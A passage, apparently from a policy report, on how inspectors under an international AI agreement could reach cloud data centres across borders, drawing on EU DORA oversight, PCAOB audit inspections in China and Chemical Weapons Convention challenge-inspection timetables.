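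In the Nuctech order, the court weighed the same kind of conflict, between the risk that the group would face penalties in China and the EU's interest in effective investigations. It sided with the Commission because Nuctech had chosen to do business in Europe and chosen where to keep its emails. An AI lab also chooses its cloud regions, so it would probably fare no better by arguing that it risked penalties abroad.

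A company may still refuse to comply if complying could send its staff to prison. European trade investigators then use other evidence, which they call "facts available" and which is often unfavourable to the company. In a 2010–2011 case about coated paper, Chinese banks withheld loan documents, citing confidentiality. According to Geopolitechs, the European Commission substituted much higher interest rates, including those of lower-rated companies in Taiwan, and concluded that the paper makers had received large subsidies. The producers challenged this in court and lost.

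AI inspectors could use a milder version. If a lab withheld logs for 2,000 chip-hours, inspectors could treat those hours as suspect until the lab explained them. But a mistaken inference in a trade case costs a company money, while under the draft AI agreement it might contribute to sanctions or even an attack on a data centre. It would be safer to let missing records justify only limited steps, such as pausing the lab's work at that site, and to require positive evidence for anything more serious. An inference also doesn't help inspectors find a hidden checkpoint.

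### How much computing the United States could reach

If these legal problems were solved, the value of orders from a home state would depend on how many foreign data centres its companies run. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) made the first rough estimate in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* For each of 193 countries, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether the country had any "sovereign" computing projects, such as data centres or supercomputers. They ran ordinary searches where needed and checked every entry in the dataset by hand.

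The researchers listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects had published their computing capacity, so they used investment value as a stand-in.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value |
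|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% |
| Other company from the host state | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

American companies accounted for 27 per cent of the projects reported to involve AI, but 56 per cent by value, because they tend to run the larger projects.

Richardson and colleagues then combined the 48 per cent with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. The calculation assumes that investment abroad is proportional to capacity:

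0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the American government has some legal claim over about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity, through either its territory or its companies.

The figure is very uncertain because the operators of some projects are unidentified. If American companies ran none of these projects, their share of foreign investment would stay at 48 per cent. If they ran all of them, it would be 84 per cent, and the American total would rise to about 93 per cent. The true figure could also be below 76 per cent, because China publishes little about its data centres and American companies are unlikely to run many of those centres.

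The data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, so it misses most of the plans for the one-gigawatt-scale campuses that labs are now leasing abroad, including the Abu Dhabi project led by an Emirati company. Planned projects may never open, and 12 per cent of those in the dataset had suffered delays, cancellations or other setbacks.

The term "operator" also covers very different companies. The study's list of American operators includes Amazon, Microsoft and Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own machines. If served with an order, Amazon could hand over a tenant's account records, but Equinix might be able to provide only electricity readings and a list of who had entered the building.

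The study is therefore stronger evidence that the American government could reach a great deal of foreign capacity than it is of the exact amount. That reach also varies by country. American companies were the only identified operators, by investment value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were in eight. The researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

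### What a home state can and cannot deliver

In the four-country example, A is the home state of both the lab and the provider, so it could order a good deal without any foreign visit:

| What inspectors want | Could A order it? | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records for B, C and D | Yes, from the provider | A secrecy law in the host state |
| The agents' logs in C | Yes, from the lab | Deletion before the order, or a ban by C |
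| A copy of the checkpoint in D | Yes, from the lab | A ban by D, or access limited to staff there |
| An end to the training in B | Yes, from either company | A copy restarted with another provider |
| A count of the chips in B | Only the provider's own count | Inspectors need B's consent to check it |
| A search for undeclared machines | No | Inspectors need the host state's consent |

The main advantage is speed, since a provider can suspend an account within minutes, even in a non-party country that would never admit an inspector.

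The records would still come from the companies under investigation or from their suppliers. Without a visit, inspectors could not compare a provider's list of chips with the racks in the hall, or discover that someone had connected another cluster. Inspectors can use orders to companies to learn where to go and to keep the evidence in place until they arrive, but they need a host's consent to check it.

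A cannot compel a provider with a different home state unless the provider also does enough business in A. At the West Virginia site, for example, the United States might need British help to obtain any records that Nscale keeps in London. If the lab moved its work to a Chinese or Emirati provider abroad, A could still give orders to the lab, but inspectors would no longer have independent records to check the lab's answers against.

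Host states may also resist. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's approval. Such admissions encourage governments to prefer local providers, and frequent inspection orders would too. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate its claims with host countries, and suggest it might encourage American companies to keep operating in strategic locations.

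Finally, this works only if the home state wants the information. An American order can reach a data centre in Malaysia, but no other government has comparable power over the much larger capacity inside the United States, most of which American companies run. Other parties would rely on the US government to investigate American labs. They would have good reason to insist that the agreement let inspectors request an order themselves and treat a refusal as a violation by the home state.

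## How do regulators already inspect companies outside their territory?

Some regulators can inspect foreign companies without relying on the home state to investigate. They control access to things the companies want, such as customers or investors, and require inspection in exchange. The European Union uses this approach to supervise the cloud providers its banks depend on. The United States used the threat of losing access to its stock exchanges to gain access to the records of Chinese audit firms after years of refusals.

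### How the EU chooses the providers it supervises

Many European banks run their payments and records on the same few clouds, so one provider's failure could disrupt them all. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, therefore puts the most important technology suppliers to financial firms under direct EU oversight. Few-Wiegratz (2026) notes in *DORA ESA Oversight Framework* that this oversight applies wherever a supplier has its headquarters.

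Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which technology suppliers to designate as critical. They start from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical work, and how easily they could replace it. The supplier has six weeks to respond before the authorities decide. A supplier can also request designation, according to a supervisors' report reproduced by RegAlert.

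On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical ICT providers under DORA. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says the list also covers companies that run data centres and networks. A foreign regulator can therefore already inspect Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and Oracle, which owns OpenAI's chips in Abilene, though for a different purpose.

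Each provider's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities covers the relevant part of the financial sector. EIOPA, the insurance authority, says the three work as "one team", with help from national supervisors.

### What the overseers can do

Inside the EU, the Lead Overseer can demand documents, enter a provider's offices and data centres, and seal rooms or records for as long as an inspection requires. Its staff can copy files, summon the provider's representatives to explain them, and ask for records of telephone calls and data traffic. They normally give reasonable notice, but can arrive unannounced if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

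The overseer then makes recommendations, and the provider has 60 days to accept them or give reasons for rejecting them. Under Article 35 (European Union, 2022), the overseer can advise a provider not to subcontract critical work to a company outside the EU if this would pose a clear and serious risk. An AI inspectorate could use a similar power when a provider plans to move a lab's work to a non-party.

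A provider that refuses documents or entry has at least 30 days to comply. After that, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. For a company with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be about $2.7 million a day, or $500 million in total. That is less than 0.5 per cent of what Anthropic has promised to pay Google, so a provider might accept the fine to protect a customer of that size.

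Losing its bank customers would hurt the provider more. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend or end their contracts with the provider. The banks have to obey because they are regulated, even though they have done nothing wrong.

This threat would need some changes to work for AI, because the customer that matters most is the lab under suspicion. An order to stop using the provider might suit the lab well if it had already copied its checkpoints elsewhere. The parties would need the power to bar the provider from selling to other customers on their territory, and a government whose own hospitals and ministries used that cloud would hesitate to use that power.

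### When the overseers can go abroad

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) includes a rule meant to make foreign visits unnecessary. EU financial firms may use a critical technology provider from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated as critical. For the first group of providers, that period ended in November 2026. The subsidiary gives the overseer a company it can question and fine under EU law, but the provider can still store and process data anywhere.

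Under Article 36 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Exercise of the powers of the Lead Overseer outside the Union* (2022), the overseer may visit premises outside the EU only if it can't do its job through the subsidiary or at premises inside the EU. According to *Preamble 81 To 90, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, the provider must also consent, and the host country's authorities must know about the visit and not have objected.

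| | Premises in the EU | Premises outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a visit | Any need of the oversight work | Only if work inside the EU is not enough, and the visit directly concerns services to EU financial firms |
| Provider's consent | Not required | Required |
| Host government | Bound by EU law | Must have official notice and raise no objection |
| Examining and copying records | Yes | Yes |
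| Interviews | Can summon the provider's representatives | Only with people who agree |
| Sealing rooms, demanding traffic records | Yes | No |

Lacking the two powers in the last row would be a serious problem for AI inspectors. Traffic records might show that machines in B exchange data with machines in C, and a seal would stop staff from removing a drive. Drafters who borrow Article 36 should add both powers.

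Its definition of premises is much more useful. It covers any place outside the EU that a provider has "owned, or used in any way" to serve EU financial firms, including administrative offices. This avoids arguing over who has "operational control" of a building, since a company that leases a hall uses it just as much as one that owns it. According to the introductory text, overseers should also be able to examine the places from which a provider manages its services, as well as those where the machines are. On that wording, inspections could include a control plane in another country.

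A no-objection rule is also easier for a host government to accept than a rule that requires its approval. Country D, which is not a party to the agreement, might be unwilling to sign a document that recognised an AI inspectorate, but under a no-objection rule it would only have to receive a letter and stay silent. The parties could require cloud providers to consent in advance to inspections of all their data centres, as a condition of selling cloud services in the parties' markets. Inspectors could then see the storage system in D if they had visas and D's government did not object.

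If the provider or the host refuses, the overseer must work from the facts and documents it has. The European Union's *Exercise Of The Powers Of The Lead Overseer Outside The Union* also requires it to record how the refusal affected its work and take this into account in its recommendations. A provider that keeps inspectors out of a foreign data centre may therefore face stricter advice about using it for European banks.

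DORA could not itself give AI inspectors access to a data centre. Overseers examine how a provider manages the risk of failures and attacks, and a lab's training run has nothing to do with services to a bank, even if both use the same building. The oversight system is also new, and the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) expect to revise their guide to it as they gain experience. For now, DORA is better evidence of how to write such powers than of how companies and foreign governments respond to them.

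### Why China kept American inspectors out

The American audit inspections have a longer record and have met much more resistance. An outside auditor must check the accounts of every company whose shares trade on an American exchange. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these auditors, including foreign ones. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and concluded, and they interview the staff who did the work.

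The board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions. By 2021 it had made agreements with over 20 foreign authorities, according to its report, as quoted by Thomson Reuters. China had persistently prevented a working agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes the earlier attempts. In 2009 China's securities regulator restricted American access to audit papers, citing national security. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but it stalled after the Americans soon concluded that they were not seeing enough. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, a Chinese law has also barred companies since March 2020 from giving financial information to American regulators without official permission.

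Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under this law, the PCAOB decides whether a foreign government is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If it finds obstruction for three years in a row, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must ban trading in the shares of companies that use those auditors. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years.

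In December 2021, the PCAOB made its first findings of obstruction, which covered mainland China and Hong Kong. They affected 15 audit firms, whose clients included 191 listed companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total. The Chinese government had imposed the obstruction, so neither the auditors nor their clients could remove it. The law's threat to the companies was meant to get the government to change its position.

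### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Neither government published the text, reportedly at China's request, and their descriptions of it differed. The table combines the American account of the terms, from the PCAOB (2022), with the Congressional Research Service's summary of the Chinese statements.

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
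|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the audits? | The PCAOB alone, without consulting China | The two sides communicate thoroughly when planning inspections |
| How do inspectors get the papers? | They see complete papers and keep what they need | Chinese officials obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Who is at the interviews? | Inspectors have direct access to everyone involved | Chinese officials take part |
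| What about sensitive data? | Nothing is blacked out, but inspectors may only view some of it | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect it |

*Fact Check*, in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, likewise describes the Americans receiving papers through the Chinese side after advance coordination. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2022) explains that inspectors could see certain "restricted data" only in camera, or in a private viewing. In a letter published by Senator Rick Scott's office, critics in Congress complained that this arrangement let the Chinese government control access and withhold some categories of information.

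The PCAOB tested the protocol before accepting it. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong between September and November 2022 inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. The board deliberately chose kinds of audits that China had previously refused to open, including those of large state-owned companies.

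The inspectors began with five audits, three at one firm and two at the other. They added one at each firm after learning more about the firms' work for other auditors, and an eighth because one firm disclosed new information on the first day. A state that had agreed to a fixed list could have refused these additions. AI inspectors would also need to be able to expand an inspection after it starts, because a lab's records might reveal another account or cloud region that nobody had mentioned.

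The board also tested whether it could take evidence away by requesting one batch of documents halfway through and another at the end. China delivered both on time. Chinese officials arranged all the interviews the inspectors requested, and other PCAOB staff took formal testimony for separate investigations. On 15 December the board withdrew its findings of obstruction, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban.

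In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it had examined and in three of the four at PwC. In each of these seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. These findings do not mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board said it often finds similar problems when it inspects a country for the first time.

The findings are reasonable evidence that the inspectors saw real working papers, because a firm that could alter its files would presumably have hidden such faults. They are weaker evidence that China withheld nothing, because its government cared about protecting state secrets and had little reason to protect an accounting firm from criticism. The PCAOB also had an interest in reporting that its agreement had worked.

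### What happened after the first inspections

By market value, the two firms audited 40 per cent of the US-listed companies that had auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. The PCAOB aimed to reach 99 per cent by the end of 2023. In that year's round, its inspectors looked at three or four clients at each of the Chinese units of PwC, EY and Deloitte, according to sources quoted by the Taipei Times (2023). That is nine to 12 audits across three very large firms, so inspectors relied heavily on sampling.

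Punishments followed, including $7.9 million in fines in November 2023 for three firms based in China and four individuals (PCAOB, *All International Updates*). In July 2025 the board revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over audits that included one of the coffee chain Luckin (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day*). The inspections have continued, and in December 2025 the PCAOB issued reports on Da Hua, a mainland firm, and on BDO in Hong Kong.

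The PCAOB had no finding of obstruction in effect against any country at the end of 2025, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. It must consider whether to make one at least once a year. But American officials have since become more suspicious. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the PCAOB's new members (Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026)). The new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026).

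In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls this the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board, and reports that the American side repeated that it would not lower its standards for inspections in China. In 2022, China had required the inspectors to work from Hong Kong. The change suggests that a state may accept inspectors in more sensitive places after several visits have gone well.

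### Did the threat of delisting open the files?

The timing suggests that the law prompted China to sign the agreement. Nearly 20 years of negotiation, a memorandum and a pilot had not produced full access. China signed the protocol less than two years after Congress passed the law, and eight months after the first findings of obstruction. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law likely prompted the agreement, and the PCAOB said access was possible only because of the law. No other explanation fits the dates as well, though this is one case, and relations between the two governments may also have mattered.

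Most countries cooperated without such a threat. The PCAOB had already negotiated its other agreements, so an AI inspectorate could probably do the same with many host states and reserve penalties for those that refused.

A threat of this kind also works only while its target values what it could lose. Chinese companies made a record-low number of American stock market debuts in the first half of 2026, although many still plan to list there, according to *Why do mainland Chinese firms refuse to give up on Wall Street* (Wu, 2026). If fewer companies needed American investors, China would lose less by withdrawing inspectors' access. Similarly, a country that made its own AI chips and ran its own clouds could ignore an agreement that offered it either.

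The law was also slow, allowing three years of obstruction before a trading ban. Even the later two-year limit would be too long to be useful against a lab that can copy a checkpoint in minutes. An AI agreement would need penalties that start within days, such as suspending a provider's right to take new customers.

### A local company and a room to read in

Both systems depend on having a company that the regulator can act against. DORA requires a subsidiary in the EU, and foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must register with the PCAOB, which can fine them or bar them from that work. But a local company may not have the records. Nuctech had subsidiaries in the EU but still argued that it could not hand over emails held in China. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern in 2022. The big audit firms' mainland branches are separate from their Hong Kong branches,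 and China might have limited what the mainland branches sent to Hong Kong.

An AI agreement could therefore require each large provider and lab to have a subsidiary in every party where it does significant business, and to give that subsidiary working access to the company's records in all regions. Inspectors in C would then have someone to question about the training in B. B and C could also act when A, the lab's home state, was reluctant. However, the subsidiary's staff might still be unable to explain the research.

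Holding the inspections in Hong Kong solved a different problem, because the Americans could work there without entering the mainland. Hong Kong is part of China, so it was hardly neutral, but it has its own legal system. China could check documents before they left the mainland. For AI, inspectors might read agents' logs in a secure room in a country that both sides trusted, with the most sensitive files on machines that could not make copies. The lab and its home state could send observers.

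Inspectors at an AI lab would have far more material to read than the inspectors in 2022, who reviewed thousands of pages. Ten thousand research agents each writing 100 tokens per second would produce about 346 gigabytes of text a day, or about 115 million pages at 3,000 characters each. Inspectors would need their own search software and AI models in the room, and the lab would want to check that these tools could not be used to take its secrets out.

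Audit rules also reduce the harm from advance notice. The two firms learned of their selection after 26 August 2022, and the inspectors planned to arrive by mid-September, so the firms could have had more than two weeks to prepare. But American rules require auditors to complete each file soon after they issue their report, delete nothing from it afterwards, and keep it for seven years. A similar rule could require labs to lock their agents' logs at the end of each experiment and send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of them, so that inspectors could detect any later change.

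Audit inspectors examine working papers, which are the actual object of the inspection. An AI lab's logs only describe work done on machines elsewhere, so examining them in a reading room cannot replace a visit to the data centre.

### A state that hides its own programme

None of this pressure works well on a government that is secretly doing the research itself. A state laboratory doesn't serve European banks, sell shares in New York or need a subsidiary abroad. A regulator also has little to withhold from a laboratory that already has its chips.

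The government can also remove its most sensitive organisations from a market before inspectors arrive. In August 2022, two weeks before the audit protocol was signed, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing cost and administrative burden. Leaving was legal and put their future audits out of the PCAOB's reach, though the PCAOB still inspected audits of other sensitive companies.

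Finding the secret programme would be harder still. The EU's overseers choose from contracts that banks have declared, and the PCAOB chooses from firms that have registered with it, so neither has to search for an unlisted organisation. DORA's rule on foreign visits would not help, because the government running the programme would also be the one entitled to object to a visit.

Governments could still pressure the whole country, for example by refusing to sell it chips or cloud services until it admitted inspectors. But they would need evidence first, and a state with a secret programme could open all its commercial data centres, pass every inspection and keep its access to chips.

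## How would one inspection across several countries run?

A commercial project that rents its machines openly is easier to inspect than a secret state laboratory, but inspectors would still have to secure evidence in several countries before the project's operator could move it. The four-country example can only illustrate how they might do this, because no agreement provides for such an inspection.

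Suppose A, B and C have accepted the combined rule suggested earlier. A answers for its lab's research, while B and C answer for access to the data centres on their territory and for the accuracy of their declarations. All three have laws that let them order companies to preserve data. D has accepted none of these obligations. A fifth country, E, has a whistleblower's evidence that the lab's agents are developing a forbidden training method.

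### The chemical timetable

The closest model is the procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a guide for American companies, gives the latest time for each step, in hours after the landing:

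| Step | Declared site, boundary accepted | Undeclared site, boundary disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave | 12 | 12 |
| Inspectors reach the site and take over at the exits | 24 | 36 |
| Both sides have a final perimeter | 24 | 108 |
| Inspection begins | 27 | 108 |
| Inspection ends | 111 | 192 |

In the slower case, eight and a half days can pass between the notice and the end of the inspection. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, including nights, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it.

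These hours suit a chemical plant, where drums have to leave by lorry and traces of a chemical may remain afterwards. Some of the 84 hours are for laboratory work. According to the report of an expert workshop, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a team needs four to six hours to set up its instruments and should take its samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ends if it wants results before it leaves.

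Watching the exits is difficult even at a chemical plant. According to Tucker, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, considered the inspected state's own record of departing vehicles "utterly lacking in credibility". During one trial inspection, dozens of vehicles left at a change of shift, and the inspectors could concentrate only on tankers and large lorries carrying drums.

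Data can leave much faster. A two-terabyte checkpoint contains 16 trillion bits, so on a link of 100 gigabits per second the transfer takes:

(16 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (100 × 10⁹ bits per second) = 160 seconds

The lab could send 540 copies, one after another, between the 12-hour notice and the inspected state's deadline to start watching the gate.

A real transfer would probably be slower. *WANify* (2025), a study of data transfers between distant data centres, notes that a single connection cannot use all the capacity between them. A checkpoint that lets a lab resume training is also bigger. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than 10 terabytes for a large language model. But even at a tenth of the speed, 10 terabytes would take just over two hours, so the lab could finish the transfer long before the inspectors landed.

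Inspectors also could not read all the evidence in the 84 hours. At the writing speed assumed earlier, ten thousand agents would produce another 1.2 terabytes of text in that time. An AI inspection therefore needs a much faster start than a chemical one and a longer examination after the visit.

### From request to report

One possible timetable for the example is:

| Time | What happens | Who answers for it |
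|---|---|---|
| Before the start | E gives its evidence to the inspectorate, which approves an inspection | The inspectorate |
| Minute 0 | The inspectorate notifies A, B and C, and all three order the provider to preserve the lab's data | A, B and C, each for its own order |
| Minute 15 | The provider confirms that it has blocked deletions and large transfers; A then notifies the lab | A |
| Hour 1 | A has the lab copy the backup from D to C; the inspectorate then asks D to allow a visit | A |
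| Hour 24 | Teams enter the lab's offices in A and the data centres in B and C | A for the research; B and C for access and their declarations |
| Day 2 | D refuses the visit | A, for the lab's decision to store data there |
| Day 5 | The teams leave, and analysts continue with the preserved logs | A, for the lab's explanations |
| Day 8 | The inspectorate issues a preliminary report | The inspectorate |
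| Day 35 | It issues a final report, after comments from A, B and C | The inspectorate |

The inspectors start their questioning in A, because the contracts and the people who set the agents' goals are there. All three teams should arrive at the same time, so that the team in A can direct the other two to particular halls and racks as it learns more.

The reporting dates follow the Convention, which allows 72 hours after the team's return for a preliminary report and 30 days after the inspection for the final one. The analysts might need more than 72 hours to read the agents' logs, in which case the preliminary report could cover the chips, accounts and missing records and leave the research for later.

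Fewer people should know the location in advance than under the Convention, where all 41 council members learn it at least 12 hours before the team lands. E should also not begin by asking A for an explanation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to answer it, which would give the lab five days' warning.

Staffing would be harder too. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of the requesting and inspected states from the team. If A, B and C all counted as inspected states, the same rule for AI inspections would exclude experts from four countries, possibly including both the United States and China. Tucker also reports a language problem at a mock inspection in Brazil, where some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three-quarters of what they heard. In 2002 the OPCW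 also didn't recruit experts in forensic computing, who would make up much of an AI team.

### Serving the orders everywhere at once

The preservation orders would cover the lab's files and logs, the provider's billing records and the network records for the lab's account. The provider should save a copy of the files before blocking anything, because a failed delete command would alert the lab. It should also block large transfers, since an order that only banned deletion would let the lab copy a checkpoint abroad.

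If the lab encrypts its files and holds the key, it can make the preserved copy useless by destroying the key. A's order to the lab must therefore name the keys and the employees who control them.

The training run in B is a harder choice. If the provider stops it at once, anything not yet saved is lost, and an innocent lab loses expensive computing time. It would usually be better to let the run save a checkpoint and continue, with no large transfers out of the building. If inspectors had good evidence that the run itself was dangerous, they would want it stopped after that checkpoint.

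The orders have to take effect within minutes of each other, because the lab can reach all its machines from A. A single training job can use machines in several countries. In *AuroraRL* (2026), two chips in the United States trained a model on material generated by four others in Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland. An inspector who visited only Iceland would have seen a single chip producing text. The job ran only 13.7 per cent slower than when all four generating chips were in Canada, though the model had four billion parameters, far below the frontier.

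Inspectors have coordinated visits to multiple sites before. Soviet teams first visited two American missile bases in West Germany on the same day, 4 July 1988. In March 2023 the European Commission made unannounced inspections of fragrance companies in several EU countries, in consultation with American, British and Swiss competition authorities. A senior employee of one company, IFF, deleted WhatsApp messages after learning of the inspection, and the Commission later fined the company €15.9 million. The fragrance case is closer to an inspection of AI research because it involved private companies and deletable data. It also shows that inspectors need to prevent deletion as well as arrive everywhere together.

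A preservation order cannot recall a checkpoint that has already left, and it works only at providers the inspectors know about. If the contracts in A reveal another provider on the first day, A can send that provider an order within minutes, but by then the lab will have had a day's warning.

### When D refuses

The copy of the backup should reach C before anyone asks D for access, because D might forbid the transfer. Inspectors can then compare the copy's hash with the one in the provider's records. If D blocks the transfer anyway, inspectors could compare the recorded hash with that of a checkpoint found in B. A match would show that the two files were the same, so inspectors could examine the one in B.

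Inspectors still could not rule out another copy in D. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council ask a non-party such as D for information, but D would not have to answer.

Under the Convention, an inspection report must assess how much access the inspectors received and how far this let them do their job. A report on an AI inspection should assess access separately for each country, so that D's refusal does not count against B or C. D would not have broken any rule, but A would have to show that it had taken all necessary measures to get inspectors in.

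### Monitoring before anyone asks

Continuous monitoring would make the speed of the inspection matter less. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already rely on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals between visits. Scher and Thiergart think joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre could be ready in under two years. They say it may also be desirable to monitor network traffic, to reduce the risk that someone improperly moves a model out.

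A permanent limit on outgoing traffic could also help. To keep a two-terabyte checkpoint from leaving within 24 hours, the limit would have to be no higher than about 185 megabits per second. Ten thousand agents that exchanged only text could work within that, since they need about 32 megabits per second. A whole cloud region needs more than the limit allows, so it would have to apply only to the lab's machines, and those machines could not also do other work that moves a lot of data.

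Power meters could reveal some hidden training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test for the regular rhythm of training in a data centre's electricity use. Within a day, the test caught most attempts to hide a long training run among declared inference. The best disguise escaped detection about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

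That would be useful in B but much less so in C, where the agents' work is itself inference. Inspectors could treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, but not as proof of a violation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current that a chip draws and gave almost the same score to hidden training, honest training and non-AI work.

The inspectorate also needs a list of locations before it can serve orders everywhere at once. The draft agreement's chip register would give it addresses but not the lab's cloud accounts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes combining providers' usage logs, tied to verified customers, with on-site audits and challenge inspections. Those logs could identify the lab's accounts.

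Inspectors could not be certain that any list of sites was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were actively hiding it.

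### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Inspectors could not visit every site on a long list, so they would have to choose. Suppose the list has 40 sites, 4 of them hold undeclared work, and inspectors pick 10 at random. They miss all four only if every one of them is among the 30 sites they do not visit:

chance of missing all four = (30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) × (27/37) ≈ 0.30

The chance of visiting at least one is therefore about 70 per cent. For that to be the chance of finding the work, the list must be complete, the work must stay where it is, and the inspectors must recognise it when they see it. The result changes a good deal with these assumptions:

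| Situation | Chance of finding undeclared work |
|---|---|
| 5 visits | 43% |
| 10 visits | 70% |
| 20 visits | 95% |
| 10 visits, all the work at one site | 25% |
| 10 visits, inspectors recognise the work half the time | 42% |
| 10 visits, after records have correctly ruled out 20 sites | 96% |
| 10 visits in turn, work moves at random between them | 65% |
| 10 visits in turn, lab clears each site before inspectors arrive | 0% |

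Moving work between sites at random hardly affects an inspection, because the inspectors are as likely to find the work at its new location as at its old one. Moving it in response to a warning matters far more. Tomei and colleagues calculate that a 40-gigabyte checkpoint, from a job on a single chip, crosses a 10-gigabit link in 34 seconds. Loading takes another 8 to 12 seconds, so a small experiment could be running elsewhere less than a minute after the inspectors arrive.

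A preservation order at all 40 sites would restore the 70 per cent even if the visits took a week, provided that the sites complied. Without an order, the ten teams would need to arrive at the same time. Tucker's scenario assumed 30 inspectors for one large chemical complex, out of an inspectorate of about 200. Ten visits on that scale would need 300 inspectors. If all ten sites were in one country, the visits would also use half of the draft agreement's annual limit of 20 challenge inspections.

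Good records are therefore more useful than extra visits. If bills and power readings correctly rule out half the sites, 10 visits to the remaining sites are slightly more likely to succeed than 20 visits made without those records.

Sampling can also reduce how much inspectors have to read. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), on checking a provider's AI work, gives an example in which someone has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A customer who checks 10 blocks at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one bad block. But a forbidden project might take up only a small part of a lab's work. With 10 bad blocks instead of 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and inspectors would have to check roughly 260 blocks to raise it to 95 per cent.

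### One desk or many buildings?

Inspectors could avoid travelling by examining the whole system from one access point, most likely the lab's offices in A. An administrator would log in while the inspectors watched, then show them every account, region, running job and checkpoint. The provider's headquarters are also in A, so a second team could get the provider's list the same day and compare it with what the administrator showed.

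Examining B and C remotely would be much faster than visiting them, and it matches the way the lab runs the project. It would also disturb fewer of the provider's other customers. To prevent objections from the host states, the agreement should include their consent to remote examination as well as to visits.

The main weakness is that everything on the screen comes from software the lab or the provider controls. An account under another company's name wouldn't appear, and the lab might have given its administrator a login that hides part of the system. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could re-run random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust, instead of the lab's own machines, and see whether they get approximately the declared result. The lab could try to fake records that pass this test, so Baker and colleagues would add further checks. Re-running declared work also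 would not detect work the lab left out of its declaration.

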